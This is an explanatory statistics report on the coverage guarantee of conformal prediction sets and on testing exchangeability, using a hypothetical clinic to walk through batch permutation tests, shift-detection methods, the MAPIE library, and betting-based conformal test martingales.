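# Testing exchangeability before relying on conformal prediction sets

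## What do conformal prediction sets promise, and when does the promise hold?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that expresses the uncertainty in a model's prediction by giving a set of possible answers instead of a single one. This prediction set might be a short list of candidate diagnoses or a range of values for a blood measurement. The user picks an error rate α in advance, and the coverage, meaning the share of cases whose set contains the true answer, is then at least 1 − α. For α = 0.1, the coverage is at least 90%. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published an early form of the method in 1998. It has since spread through machine learning because it works with any model and assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution.

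The coverage guarantee rests on one assumption, which is that the cases used to set the size of the prediction sets and the new cases are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that they could just as well have arrived in any other order. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to receive a different kind of patient, the assumption may no longer hold, and coverage may then fall with no visible sign. Statistical tests of exchangeability are meant to detect such changes. To judge how useful these tests are, we need to know fairly exactly what the sets guarantee and where the argument for that guarantee uses exchangeability.

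### How split conformal prediction builds a set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which uses separate data for training and calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the procedure as follows.

1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data, or take a model that somebody else has trained.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that grows as a case and its label fit the model less well. For a numerical prediction the usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|. For a classifier it can be one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label.
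3. Compute this score for each of the n calibration cases, which are labelled cases that played no part in training.
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take as the threshold the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
5. For a new case, go through the possible labels, score each one as if it were true, and keep every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the model is a classifier and this score is 0.8, a label enters the set when the model assigns it a probability of at least 0.2. For a patient to whom the model assigns 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for heart failure, 0.10 for bronchitis and 0.05 for a pulmonary embolism, the prediction set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

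The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new case, and it matters most when there are few calibration cases. With nine calibration cases, the threshold is the largest score. With eight, the formula requires a ninth score, which does not exist, so the set has to contain every possible label.

These steps do not require a good model. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) consider the extreme case where the scores are random noise. The sets are then random collections of labels, large enough to reach the target coverage but useless. A poor model makes the sets less precise, but their coverage does not depend on the model's quality.

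### Exchangeability and the rank of the new score

Observations Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if no reordering changes their joint probability distribution. *Exchangeability Tests*, a documentation page for the Python conformal prediction library MAPIE, compares this to a fair deck of cards, where another shuffle doesn't change what a player should expect.

Most statistics textbooks start from a stronger condition, that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every observation comes from the same distribution and none carries information about any other. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. Suppose a researcher picks patients at random, without replacement, from a register of ten, three of whom are diabetic. If the first patient is diabetic, the chance that the second one is falls from 3/10 to 2/9, so the draws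 are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because "diabetic, then healthy" has the same probability as "healthy, then diabetic". A measuring device that drifts over the year does break exchangeability, because late readings differ systematically from early ones.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability. The model was trained on separate data, so the score is a fixed function, and if the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, their 100 scores are too. If we see those scores without knowing which one belongs to the new patient, each is equally likely to be the new one. Barber and Tibshirani (2025) centre their proof on this observation in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*. If there are no ties, the rank of the new score therefore takes each value from 1 to 100 with probability 1/100. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that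 label's score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This is the same as its rank among all 100 being 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

In general, coverage without ties lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), and ties can only raise it. The argument requires only that the new score is equally likely to land in each place in the ranking, whatever the model's quality, the disease or the number of possible labels. If new patients tend to have higher scores than the calibration patients, the new score lands in the top ten places more than one time in ten, and coverage drops below 90%.

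### The conformal p-value

A second way to describe the same set leads directly to the tests. For a candidate label y, the conformal p-value is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new case's score under y) / (n + 1).

This is the rank of the new score, counted from the top and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If four of the 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, then p(y) = 5/100 = 0.05. The prediction set contains every label with p(y) > α. With α = 0.1, a label is included only if at least ten calibration scores are as large as its own, because ten give p(y) = 0.11 and nine give exactly 0.10. This is the same cutoff as the threshold at the 90th score.

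This report uses the vocabulary of hypothesis testing. A null hypothesis is the default claim that a test tries to refute. A small p-value means that data this extreme would be rare if the null hypothesis were true. The significance level is the rate of false alarms that the tester accepts beforehand. At a level of 5%, the test rejects a true null hypothesis at most one time in twenty. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false in some specified way. A test with a well-controlled significance level can still have very little power, in which case it seldom rejects a false null hypothesis. Power depends on which change has occurred, how large it is, and how many observations the tester has.

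The conformal p-value tests the null hypothesis that the new case, with label y attached, is exchangeable with the calibration cases. A user who wants a prediction assumes exchangeability, so a small p-value is evidence against the label, and the prediction set contains every label the test does not reject. Once a doctor has established the true label, a small p-value is instead evidence against exchangeability. One small value is weak evidence, since about one case in ten has a p-value of 0.1 or less even when the cases are exchangeable. An excess of small values over many cases is much stronger evidence.

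Barber and Tibshirani recall a classical inequality that connects the two readings. If the null hypothesis describes a distribution Q but the data come from P, the probability of a p-value at or below α is at most α plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. So when P and Q are close, the test cannot have high power, and the error rate of the prediction sets cannot rise by much. But the bound concerns one new case, and a small rise in the error rate can still add up to many errors across a large number of patients.

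### An average over cases and over calibration draws

The 90% is an average over new cases, not a guarantee for any individual patient, so good coverage in one group can hide bad coverage in another. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, with sets that always contain the true answer for A and never for B. The overall coverage is still the promised 90%.

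The coverage guarantee is also an average over the draw of the calibration data. A user calibrates only once, and an unlucky sample gives a threshold that is too low for every patient who follows. For i.i.d. data without ties, long-run coverage varies across calibration samples according to a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). With 99 cases and a 90% target, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a long-run coverage of 87% would not be unusual. With 1,000 cases, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92%. Exchangeability alone does not ensure that coverage settles near the target as n grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the empirical distribution of the calibration scores must also approach the true one, which need not happen with data that are only exchangeable.

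Medical readers seem especially prone to overlook this averaging. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, Jessica suggests that the method appeals to doctors partly because prediction sets resemble the differential diagnoses they already draw up. She then lists misreadings from the applied literature. Some papers present the sets as a guarantee for each individual patient, which no method can give without further assumptions. Others describe the nonconformity score as an absolute measure of how unusual a patient is, and therefore as protection against a change in the patient population. The score actually measures the fit between a case, a label and the model, and it doesn't protect against such a change because the threshold is still the one set using earlier patients.

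### Three kinds of shift

Changes between the calibration data and the new data go by different names according to what stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Suppose a hospital calibrates a chest X-ray model on patients who are mostly under 50, then uses it in a ward where most are over 70. The chance of pneumonia for a given age and image hasn't changed, but coverage can still fall. If the model is more accurate on younger patients' images, their scores are lower. Because these patients make up most of the calibration data, their scores lower the threshold, and the prediction sets for the older ward are too small.

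Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, many more patients have influenza in winter than in summer, but those who have it show the same fevers and coughs.

Concept shift is a change in how labels relate to inputs. For example, if a medical body lowered the blood-sugar level at which doctors diagnose diabetes, some patients who counted as healthy last year would now count as diabetic, even though the patients and their readings are the same.

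These three kinds of shift overlap more than their definitions suggest. An influenza wave also raises the chance that a given patient with a cough has influenza, so the relation between label and input changes too. It is still a label shift because the whole change comes from the label frequencies. Real changes in a hospital can easily combine all three kinds.

### A clinic where coverage falls

A hypothetical clinic illustrates how a shift can affect coverage. The clinic uses a model to distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, with prediction sets calibrated to 90% coverage. At calibration, 10% of the patients are ill, and the sets contain the true label for 60% of the ill patients and 93.3% of the healthy ones. Out of 1,000 patients, the sets contain the true label for 60 of the 100 ill and about 840 of the 900 healthy, so overall coverage is 90%.

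Then the clinic starts taking referrals from other practices, and 30% of its patients are now ill. The model and threshold are unchanged, and ill and healthy patients each look the same as before, so this is a pure label shift. The sets still contain the true label for 60% of ill patients and 93.3% of healthy patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% ill | 30% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, set contains the true label | 60 of 100 | 180 of 300 |
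| Healthy, set contains the true label | 840 of 900 | 653 of 700 |
| Coverage | 90% | 83.3% |

Coverage has fallen by almost seven percentage points, although the sets are no worse for any kind of patient than before. The number of ill patients whose set omits their illness has tripled, from 40 to 120 per thousand patients. The total variation distance here is 0.2, so the inequality from Barber and Tibshirani gives an upper limit of 30% on the error rate, compared with the actual 16.7%. If the share of ill patients had instead dropped to 5%, exchangeability would also have failed, but coverage would have risen to 91.7%.

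A clinic that knew about the change could restore the guarantee by weighting its calibration scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works if each score's weight is proportional to the new frequency of its label divided by the old one, which is 3 for the ill and about 0.78 for the healthy. A separate threshold for each label would have protected the clinic against any label shift, but it would have produced larger sets and required many calibration cases of each label. With 99 calibration cases, the clinic would have about ten ill ones, and its threshold for "ill" would be the largest score among them. Both remedies require the distribution of inputs within each label to stay the same. Correcting for an arbitrary change would require knowing how the joint distribution of labels and inputs had changed, which users seldom know.

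The clinic may well not know this, because checking coverage means comparing the sets with the truth, and in daily use the staff see only the sets. They might notice that the label "ill" appears more often, but that would also happen with correct sets in a sicker population. They also can't pick out the 120 patients whose sets omit their illness, because nothing on the screen distinguishes them from patients whose sets are correct.

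The usual check on an implementation, which Angelopoulos and Bates recommend, is to split the labelled data at random many times, calibrating on one part and measuring coverage on the other. This finds programming errors, but it too would miss a change in the clinic's patients. The random split makes the two parts exchangeable by construction, so coverage on the clinic's old data would stay near 90% either way.

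Fresh labels would let the clinic test whether coverage has fallen, though not with certainty. For example, it could establish the true condition of 100 randomly chosen recent patients and raise an alarm if 16 or more of their prediction sets omit it. If coverage is still 90%, this rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time (its significance level). If coverage has fallen to 83.3%, it raises an alarm only about 60% of the time (its power). According to MAPIE, the labels need not arrive at once or cover every case, and a sample labelled each month can be enough. In medicine, though, the true condition may not be known until after a biopsy or months of follow-up, and patients whom the model has cleared may never have either. Until the labels arrive, the clinic can only compare the inputs and the model's outputs with those from calibration.

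## How is a finished batch of calibration and test data tested?

After a month, the clinic has records for its calibration cases and for the patients it has seen since the new referrals began. The standard way to test a finished batch like this is a permutation test. If the data are exchangeable, every order of the cases is equally likely. A pattern in the actual order, such as higher scores among the later patients, should then seldom be much stronger than in random shuffles of the same cases.

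### The permutation test

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a test statistic, which is a number that tends to be large when exchangeability fails in the way the tester fears. An example is the mean score of the new patients minus the mean score of the calibration cases.
2. Compute the statistic for the data in their actual order.
3. Shuffle the cases at random, keeping each patient's inputs and label together, and compute the statistic again. Do this B times.
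4. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the actual one. The p-value is (1 + count) / (B + 1).

If the data are exchangeable, this p-value is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. This follows from the same ranking argument that gives the coverage guarantee. The actual order and the B shuffled ones make B + 1 orderings, each equally likely to have the largest statistic. As *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out, conformal prediction is itself a permutation test, and its validity requires no assumption about the statistic.

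The test's power, however, depends on the statistic. MAPIE gives the overall mean as an example of a useless one. Shuffling doesn't change the mean, so every shuffle ties with the actual order and the p-value is always 1.

The "1 +" in the numerator counts the actual order. Without it, the p-value would be 0 whenever no shuffle reached the actual statistic. With 19 shuffles of exchangeable data, that happens about one time in twenty, so a tester would regularly report overwhelming evidence of a change that had not occurred. Angelopoulos and colleagues recount that statisticians long left the term out because they saw the result as an estimate of the p-value over all possible orderings, until Phipson and Smyth showed in 2010 how badly this can inflate the false alarm rate. MAPIE's explanatory page omits the 1 from the formula, but the code in its reference manual, *Exchangeability Testing*,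 starts the count at 1 and computes the correct value.

For example, suppose four calibration cases have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and three new patients have scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The new mean exceeds the calibration mean by 0.35. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven scores belong to the new patients, and under exchangeability all 35 are equally likely. Only the actual choice gives a difference as large as 0.35, so the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.029. With 999 random shuffles instead of the full list, about 29 would put the three highest scores in the new group, and the p-value would be about 0.03.

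This test is one-sided because it checks only for higher scores among the new patients. A clinic that also wanted to detect lower scores could use the absolute difference in means. Giving the new patients the three lowest scores would then also produce a difference of 0.35, so the p-value would be 2/35, or 0.057, which is no longer significant at 5%. The tester has to choose the statistic before seeing the data, because picking the more favourable one afterwards would raise the false alarm rate.

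### When only the grouping matters

In the example with seven scores, the order within each group made no difference. Ignoring that order is often reasonable. If the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new cases are independent draws from a possibly different one, all the cases together are exchangeable when the two distributions are the same. Testing exchangeability then reduces to a two-sample test, a test of whether two groups of observations come from the same distribution.

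A two-sample test can miss a change within a group. Suppose the new patients' scores are unusually high in the first two weeks and unusually low in the next two, so that the month as a whole matches the calibration data. The test cannot detect this, although coverage was too low in the first two weeks. A statistic that depends on the order of all the scores can. MAPIE's permutation tests use one called "max split mean difference", which, judging by its name, tries many places to split the sequence in two and takes the largest difference in mean score. If the tester knows when the referrals began, it is usually better to compare the groups at that date only, because the maximum over many splits is larger by chance, so a real difference has to be larger to stand out.

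Both kinds of test depend on the data's original order or grouping. If the clinic pooled its records, shuffled them and then divided them into "calibration" and "new", a population with 10% ill patients and another with 30% would become two groups with about 20% each. Shuffling makes the data exchangeable, so the test would reject only at its false alarm rate, however large the change had been. This mistake is easy to make because many data-splitting programs shuffle by default. MAPIE's user guide, also titled *Exchangeability Testing*, therefore tells users to keep the data in the order they collected it or the order in which cases will arrive after deployment.

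### Four ways to compare two groups

Comparing means detects only changes in the average. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares four other procedures for detecting a change in a model's data.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares two groups on a single number, such as the nonconformity score. For each value v, it takes the share of each group at or below v, and the distance is the largest gap between the two shares. In the example above, all four calibration scores and none of the new ones are at or below 0.4, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. It also responds to changes in spread. If all calibration scores are near 0.5, while half of the new ones are near 0.3 and half near 0.7, the means are about equal but the distance is about 0.5.

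When each case consists of many measurements, Rabanser and colleagues run one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per measurement. These tests cannot detect a change that affects only the relationship between measurements. For example, if tall patients used to be heavy but are now light, height and weight could each still have the same distribution as before.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It uses a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two cases are. Rabanser and colleagues use exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between the two cases and σ is the median distance in the pooled data. The similarity is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for distant ones. The statistic is then

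MMD² = (mean similarity within the old group) + (mean similarity within the new group) − 2 × (mean similarity between the groups).

If both groups come from the same distribution, a case resembles those in the other group about as much as those in its own, and the result is near 0. If the groups form two tight clusters far apart, the result is near 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The p-value comes from a permutation test. The similarities don't depend on the grouping, so the program computes them once and only reassigns cases to groups for each permutation. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cases, which is why Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 new cases.

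Pearson's chi-squared test compares how often each class occurs in two groups. It adds up (O − E)²/E over every class in each group, where O is the observed count and E is the count expected if both groups had the same class frequencies. Suppose the clinic's model labels 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients as ill. It will then label about 15% of all patients as ill when 10% are ill, and about 25% when 30% are ill. With 200 patients in each group, that makes 30 "ill" predictions before the referrals and 50 after. The expected counts in each group are 40 "ill" and 160 "healthy" predictions. The statistic is 100/40 + 100/40 + 100/160 + 100/160 = 6.25, and the p-value is about 0.012.

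The last procedure trains a second model, a domain classifier, to tell old cases from new ones. Rabanser and colleagues divide each group in half, train the classifier on the first halves and measure its accuracy on the second halves. If nothing has changed and the groups are the same size, the classifier will be right about half of the time. If it correctly places 116 of 200 held-out cases, a binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.03. Training uses half of the data, which leaves only the other half for the test, but the classifier can also rank the new cases by how confidently it labels them as new. This gives the clinic a list of patients to look at when it searches for the cause of a change.

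### Which data to test

The clinic can apply these statistics to the patients' raw inputs, to the model's outputs, or to the nonconformity scores of the true labels. This choice limits which shifts the test can detect, even with unlimited data.

| Data tested | True labels needed? | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | No | Detectable | Detectable if the labels differ in their inputs | Only if the inputs also change |
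| Model outputs | No | Detectable if the outputs change | Detectable if the model can tell the labels apart | Only if the inputs also change |
| Scores of the true labels | Yes | Detectable if the scores change | Detectable if scores differ between labels | Detectable if the scores change |

Raw inputs contain the most information, but few of an image's thousands of pixels matter for the diagnosis. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also test images compressed by methods such as principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

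The model's outputs are another compressed version of the data, and the clinic already has them. Rabanser and colleagues took this idea from Lipton, Wang and Smola, who showed in 2018 that model outputs can be enough to detect a label shift. For example, the clinic's model predicts "ill" at a rate of 10% plus half the share of ill patients, so any change in that share changes the rate. If the model labelled 30% of both ill and healthy patients as ill, the rate would be 30% whatever the share, and a test of the predicted labels would have no power. For models with more classes, the corresponding condition is that the confusion matrix, which shows how often the model gives each prediction for each true label, has an inverse.

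Compression maps many different inputs to the same output, so it is easy to construct a shift that changes the inputs but not the outputs. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that such shifts are very rare unless an adversary designs them. That may be too optimistic for a clinic, where a model could give older patients the same mix of probabilities as younger ones but be wrong about them more often.

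No test of the inputs or the model's outputs can detect a pure concept shift. When the definition of diabetes changes, the patients, their readings and the model's predictions stay the same. The clinic has to compare the predictions with diagnoses made under the new definition, which it can do using the nonconformity scores of the true labels.

The coverage guarantee also depends on these scores. If the model was trained on separate data, exchangeable data give exchangeable scores. The argument for the guarantee uses this fact, which Kuchibhotla's *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction* (2020) states formally and MAPIE builds on. So if the scores aren't exchangeable, the data aren't either. But exchangeable scores don't imply exchangeable data, because different data can have the same scores. MAPIE's tutorial *Permutation test for exchangeability* applies the test result for the scores to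 the original data, which is correct only when the test rejects exchangeability.

The training data must stay out of the comparison. A model usually fits the cases it was trained on better than new ones, so the training cases get lower scores. A test that compares them with new patients could therefore raise an alarm even when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues train their compression methods on one set and compare a separate validation set with the new data.

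### Why one new patient is not enough

With a single new patient, the permutation test on scores reduces to the conformal p-value. With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which follows from a lemma on the ranks of exchangeable values in *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (2026). With nine calibration cases the minimum is 0.1, so a test at the 5% level can never reject. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) shows that, when no scores are tied, the actual false alarm rate is the chosen level rounded down to a multiple of 1/(n + 1), because the p-value can only take those values. With 30 calibration cases, a test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of 1/31, about 3.2%.

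Randomisation can remove the minimum on the p-value. If the new score is the highest of ten, the tester multiplies the p-value of 0.1 by a random number between 0 and 1, and rejects if the result is 0.05 or less. The false alarm rate is then exactly 5%, but because the decision depends partly on the random number, even the most extreme patient would trigger an alarm only half of the time.

More calibration cases would lower the minimum, but one patient would still be weak evidence about the population. In the clinic, the total variation distance between the old and new patients is 0.2, so by the inequality from Barber and Tibshirani, a test of a single patient at the 5% level has a power of at most 25%. One in ten patients was ill before, so an ill patient is not surprising. Rabanser and colleagues class the problem with one case as anomaly detection, which tests whether this patient is unusual,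 not whether the patients as a whole have changed.

Conformal p-values for a batch of new patients are not independent, because they all use the same calibration cases. If the calibration scores happen to be low, the new patients will all tend to look unusual. A check for too many small p-values has to account for this. For example, suppose there are nine calibration cases and two new patients from the same population. Each new patient has a 1/10 chance of scoring higher than all nine. If the p-values were independent, the chance that both do would be 1/100. It is actually 1/55, because the two new scores must be the top two of eleven.

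This dependence matters in large batches. With 99 calibration cases and 1,000 new patients, about 100 p-values should be 0.1 or lower if nothing has changed. If the p-values were independent, this count would have a standard deviation of about 9.5, and a count of 140 would be very strong evidence of a change. Random variation in the calibration sample raises the standard deviation to about 31, so a count of 140 is unsurprising. A permutation test on the pooled scores accounts for this variation because each shuffle also changes which cases serve as calibration data.

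### Combining several tests

If a clinic tests 20 measurements separately at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With Bonferroni's correction, the clinic raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the overall significance level and K is the number of tests. For 20 tests at an overall level of 5%, that threshold is 0.0025. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false alarm rate is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%.

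The argument holds however the tests depend on each other, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose this method. The measurements in their data are related in unknown ways, and less strict methods usually require assumptions about those relations. The disadvantage is that the method is stricter than necessary when the tests are closely related. If all 20 measurements were copies of one another, the overall false alarm rate would be 0.25%, and the test would lose power needlessly.

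Permutation tests can avoid this problem because they accept any statistic. If its 20 distances are on a common scale, the clinic can use the largest as its statistic and shuffle whole patients. This preserves the relations between measurements, and no correction is necessary. Bonferroni's correction would also require more shuffles. The smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), so 19 shuffles are just enough to reach 0.05, but reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 takes 399.

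### Stopping the shuffles early

Shuffling can be slow when the statistic takes long to compute, and many shuffles are unnecessary if the result is clear after a few. But a tester who stops as soon as the p-value reaches the significance level will reject exchangeable data too often. At a level of 10%, such data have a one in ten chance of giving a p-value of 0.1 after nine shuffles, and every further shuffle adds another chance of a false rejection.

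MAPIE's sequential tests solve this with imaginary bets. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each shuffle, bets on whether the shuffled data's statistic will be at least as large as the original data's. If the data are exchangeable, the odds are fair, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At the 5% level, the test therefore rejects exchangeability when the wealth reaches 20. It stops without rejecting if the wealth falls below 0.05.

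The simplest of MAPIE's three strategies, "aggressive", bets all its wealth that the next shuffle will give a smaller statistic than the actual data. If it wins every bet, its wealth after t shuffles is t + 1, so it reaches 20 after 19 wins. A single loss takes it to zero. The "binomial" and "binomial mixture" strategies spread their bets, so they can survive some losses.

The tutorial applies all three strategies to 500 simulated observations, once with exchangeable errors and once with a large jump in the second half, at a significance level of 10% and with a maximum of 200 shuffles. All three give the right answer for both datasets. Five of the six runs stop after 101 shuffles, the earliest the default settings allow. The binomial strategy uses all 200 on the data with the jump, probably because of the same restriction. By the formula in the code, if no shuffled statistic reaches the actual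 one, the strategy's wealth passes the rejection threshold of 10 within the first 20 shuffles but has fallen below 3 by the time stopping is possible. The test still rejects exchangeability because the result depends on the highest wealth reached.

### A batch test in MAPIE

MAPIE's *Permutation test with a fitted classifier* shows the whole workflow on 360 simulated cases with three classes. The script splits the cases without shuffling into 180 for training, 90 for calibration and 90 for testing, and trains a classifier on the training cases. It then joins the calibration and test cases in their original order, computes a nonconformity score for each from its true label, and runs a permutation test with 200 shuffles at the 10% significance level. The test does not reject exchangeability, so the script calibrates the prediction sets, which contain 1.03 labels on average.

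To show a rejection, the script then changes the label of every test case to the next class. The p-value drops to 0.1 at the ninth shuffle, the earliest it could. This confirms that the code works, but a clinic would normally face a far subtler change than an error in every label.

If the user has no trained model, MAPIE can train a default one on part of the data it receives. This leaves fewer cases for the test, so the tutorial recommends supplying a trained model.

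The library also has a wrapper that runs six tests, four based on permutations and two on the betting methods for data streams. MAPIE's *Exchangeability testing on a fixed dataset* uses it with the default settings, and on data with an abrupt shift, one of the six tests fails to reject exchangeability. The wrapper applies the same level, 5% by default, to every test without a Bonferroni correction. If a user treats any rejection as an alarm, the false alarm rate could approach 30% in the worst case. It is probably well below that, because the four permutation tests use the same statistic and will mostly agree. To guarantee an overall rate of at most 5%, a user can set the level for each test to 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

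In the same example, once the data pass the exchangeability test, they are split at random into a calibration half and a test half. The random split alone ensures average coverage on the test half, so the exchangeability test matters only for later patients, and only if the batch represents them.

If the test rejects exchangeability, MAPIE advises users to look for the source of the shift, retrain or recalibrate the model if appropriate, and test again on representative data. The 5% false alarm rate applies to one test of one batch, so a clinic that tested a fresh batch every week for a year would expect two or three false alarms even if its patient population never changed.

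## How is exchangeability tested while predictions are being made?

If a clinic ran independent weekly batch tests at the 5% level, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Pooling all the data so far and retesting after every patient doesn't help, because each retest could produce a small p-value by chance. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) notes in *Betting on Moments* that repeated use inflates the false alarm rate of tests designed for a fixed sample size.

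With a Bonferroni correction for 52 tests, the clinic would raise an alarm only at a p-value below 0.001. But it would have to decide in advance how many tests it will ever run, and it would still learn of a change only at the end of a week. A conformal test martingale, which Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced in 2003, avoids both problems. It is a running total of evidence against exchangeability, updated with every case. The clinic can check it as often and for as long as it likes, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen at the start.

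### A stream of independent p-values

The batch tests compared every new patient with the same calibration cases, which made the conformal p-values depend on each other. The standard martingale instead uses a comparison pool that grows. Each case joins the pool on arrival, and its p-value is

p = (number of scores in the pool above the new score + τ × number equal to it) / (size of the pool).

The pool includes the new case, and τ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the tenth case has the fourth-highest score of the ten, with no ties, three scores are higher and one, its own, is equal. Its p-value is then (3 + τ)/10, which is between 0.3 and 0.4.

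If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform, meaning every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They are independent because each new score's rank doesn't depend on the earlier ranks. For example, the tenth score is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the first ten, whatever order the first nine came in. The chance that the tenth score is the highest so far and the eleventh then exceeds it is therefore 1/10 × 1/11.

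As with a batch, the choice of scores limits which shifts the test can detect.

### Betting against uniform p-values

As in the betting tests that stop shuffling early, the tester starts with a wealth of 1, but now bets on the p-value of each new case. The tester chooses a betting function f before seeing the p-value p, then multiplies the wealth by f(p). The function must never be negative and must average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. If the p-value is uniform, this makes the bet fair, because the expected wealth after the bet equals the wealth before it. A process with this property is called a martingale.

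Suppose the tester fears that new patients will have higher scores, and therefore smaller p-values, than earlier ones. A simple bet on small p-values is

f(p) = 1 − (p − 0.5).

A p-value of 0 gives a factor of 1.5, a p-value of 0.5 gives 1, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. A p-value of 0.1 gives 1.4, so eight in a row bring the wealth to 14.8, and a ninth brings it to 1.4⁹ = 20.7.

Real changes rarely produce such a streak. If the p-values after a change follow the density 1.5 − p, their average is about 0.42 instead of 0.5. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by about 0.043 per case on average, so the wealth takes about 70 cases to grow from 1 to 20.

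### Ville's inequality

The early-stopping tests for shuffles also used a wealth of 20 as their threshold at the 5% level. At the 1% level, the threshold is 100. Both thresholds follow from a result Jean Ville published in 1939, that fair bets turn a wealth of 1 into 1/α with probability at most α.

To see why, suppose the tester stops betting once their wealth reaches 20 and keeps the money. Every bet was fair, so their expected wealth on any date is still 1. Because wealth is never negative, a chance above 5% of holding at least 20 on that date would make the expected wealth greater than 20 × 0.05 = 1. The chance of having reached 20 by any date, however late, is therefore at most 5%, and so is the chance of ever reaching it.

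The inequality holds for every betting rule, as long as the tester chooses each bet before seeing the p-value. Bad bets can't raise the false alarm rate above α, but they reduce power.

### How to choose the bets

If the tester knew the density of the p-values after the change, the best bet would be that density, because it makes the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest on average. Betting rules differ in how they handle the density being unknown.

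The plug-in rule, which Fedorova and colleagues proposed in 2012, estimates the density of the p-values from those seen so far and uses the estimate as the next bet. In principle it can exploit any lasting departure from uniformity. But the estimate takes many cases to become accurate. If it weights all past p-values equally, a long normal period will also keep it nearly flat for some time after a change.

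The Simple Jumper uses straight-line betting functions. In the version in *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021), it divides the initial wealth equally between three accounts. One bets on small p-values with the function above, another bets on large ones with 1 + (p − 0.5), and the third doesn't bet. Before each case, 1% of the money in every account is pooled and divided equally among the three. An account that has lost nearly everything therefore gets new money and can grow if the p-values shift in its favour. However, the Simple Jumper starts more slowly. If every p-value is 0.1, its total wealth passes 20 at the thirteenth value instead of the ninth, because only a third of its money is initially on the right bet.

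The Simple Jumper uses straight-line betting functions, which respond to the average p-value, so it has little power when scores become more extreme in both directions at once. For example, if the p-values alternate between 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.5, and the bet on small values multiplies the wealth by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 with each pair.

Hallberg Szabadváry addresses this with Legendre polynomials, a family of curves that each average to zero and respond to different features of a distribution. The polynomial of degree one is a straight line and gives the Simple Jumper. The one of degree two gives the bet

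f(p) = 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1),

which rewards p-values near both ends if ε is positive and p-values near the middle if ε is negative. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 1.23 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so the alternating sequence brings the wealth past 20 at the fifteenth value. Degree three responds to lopsidedness (skewness), and degree four to the weight of the tails (kurtosis).

A tester who doesn't know which feature will change can multiply bets of several degrees. But with five possible values of ε for each of four degrees, there are 625 combinations, and only 1/625 of the redistributed money reaches the best one. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this the "jumping tax". An alternative is to run a separate jumper for each degree and combine their average bets, which requires 20 accounts instead of 625.

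He tested these rules on a public dataset of wines with expert quality scores, using white wines as the normal data and red wines as the change. Combining degrees one and two greatly increased the final wealth but shortened the median detection delay only modestly, from 86 wines to 83 at a threshold of 100 and from 165 to 141 at a threshold of one million. At the thresholds a clinic would use, the main benefit of the higher degrees is that they can detect changes that leave the average p-value unchanged.

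### Late changes and the average time to a false alarm

Fair bets keep the expected wealth at 1, but the typical wealth falls, because the expectation depends on rare sequences with enormous gains. With the bet 1.5 − p and uniform p-values, the wealth typically shrinks by about 4% per case. After 100 normal patients it is about 0.01, and reaching 20 then takes 23 consecutive p-values of 0.1. After 1,000 normal patients, it takes more than 140.

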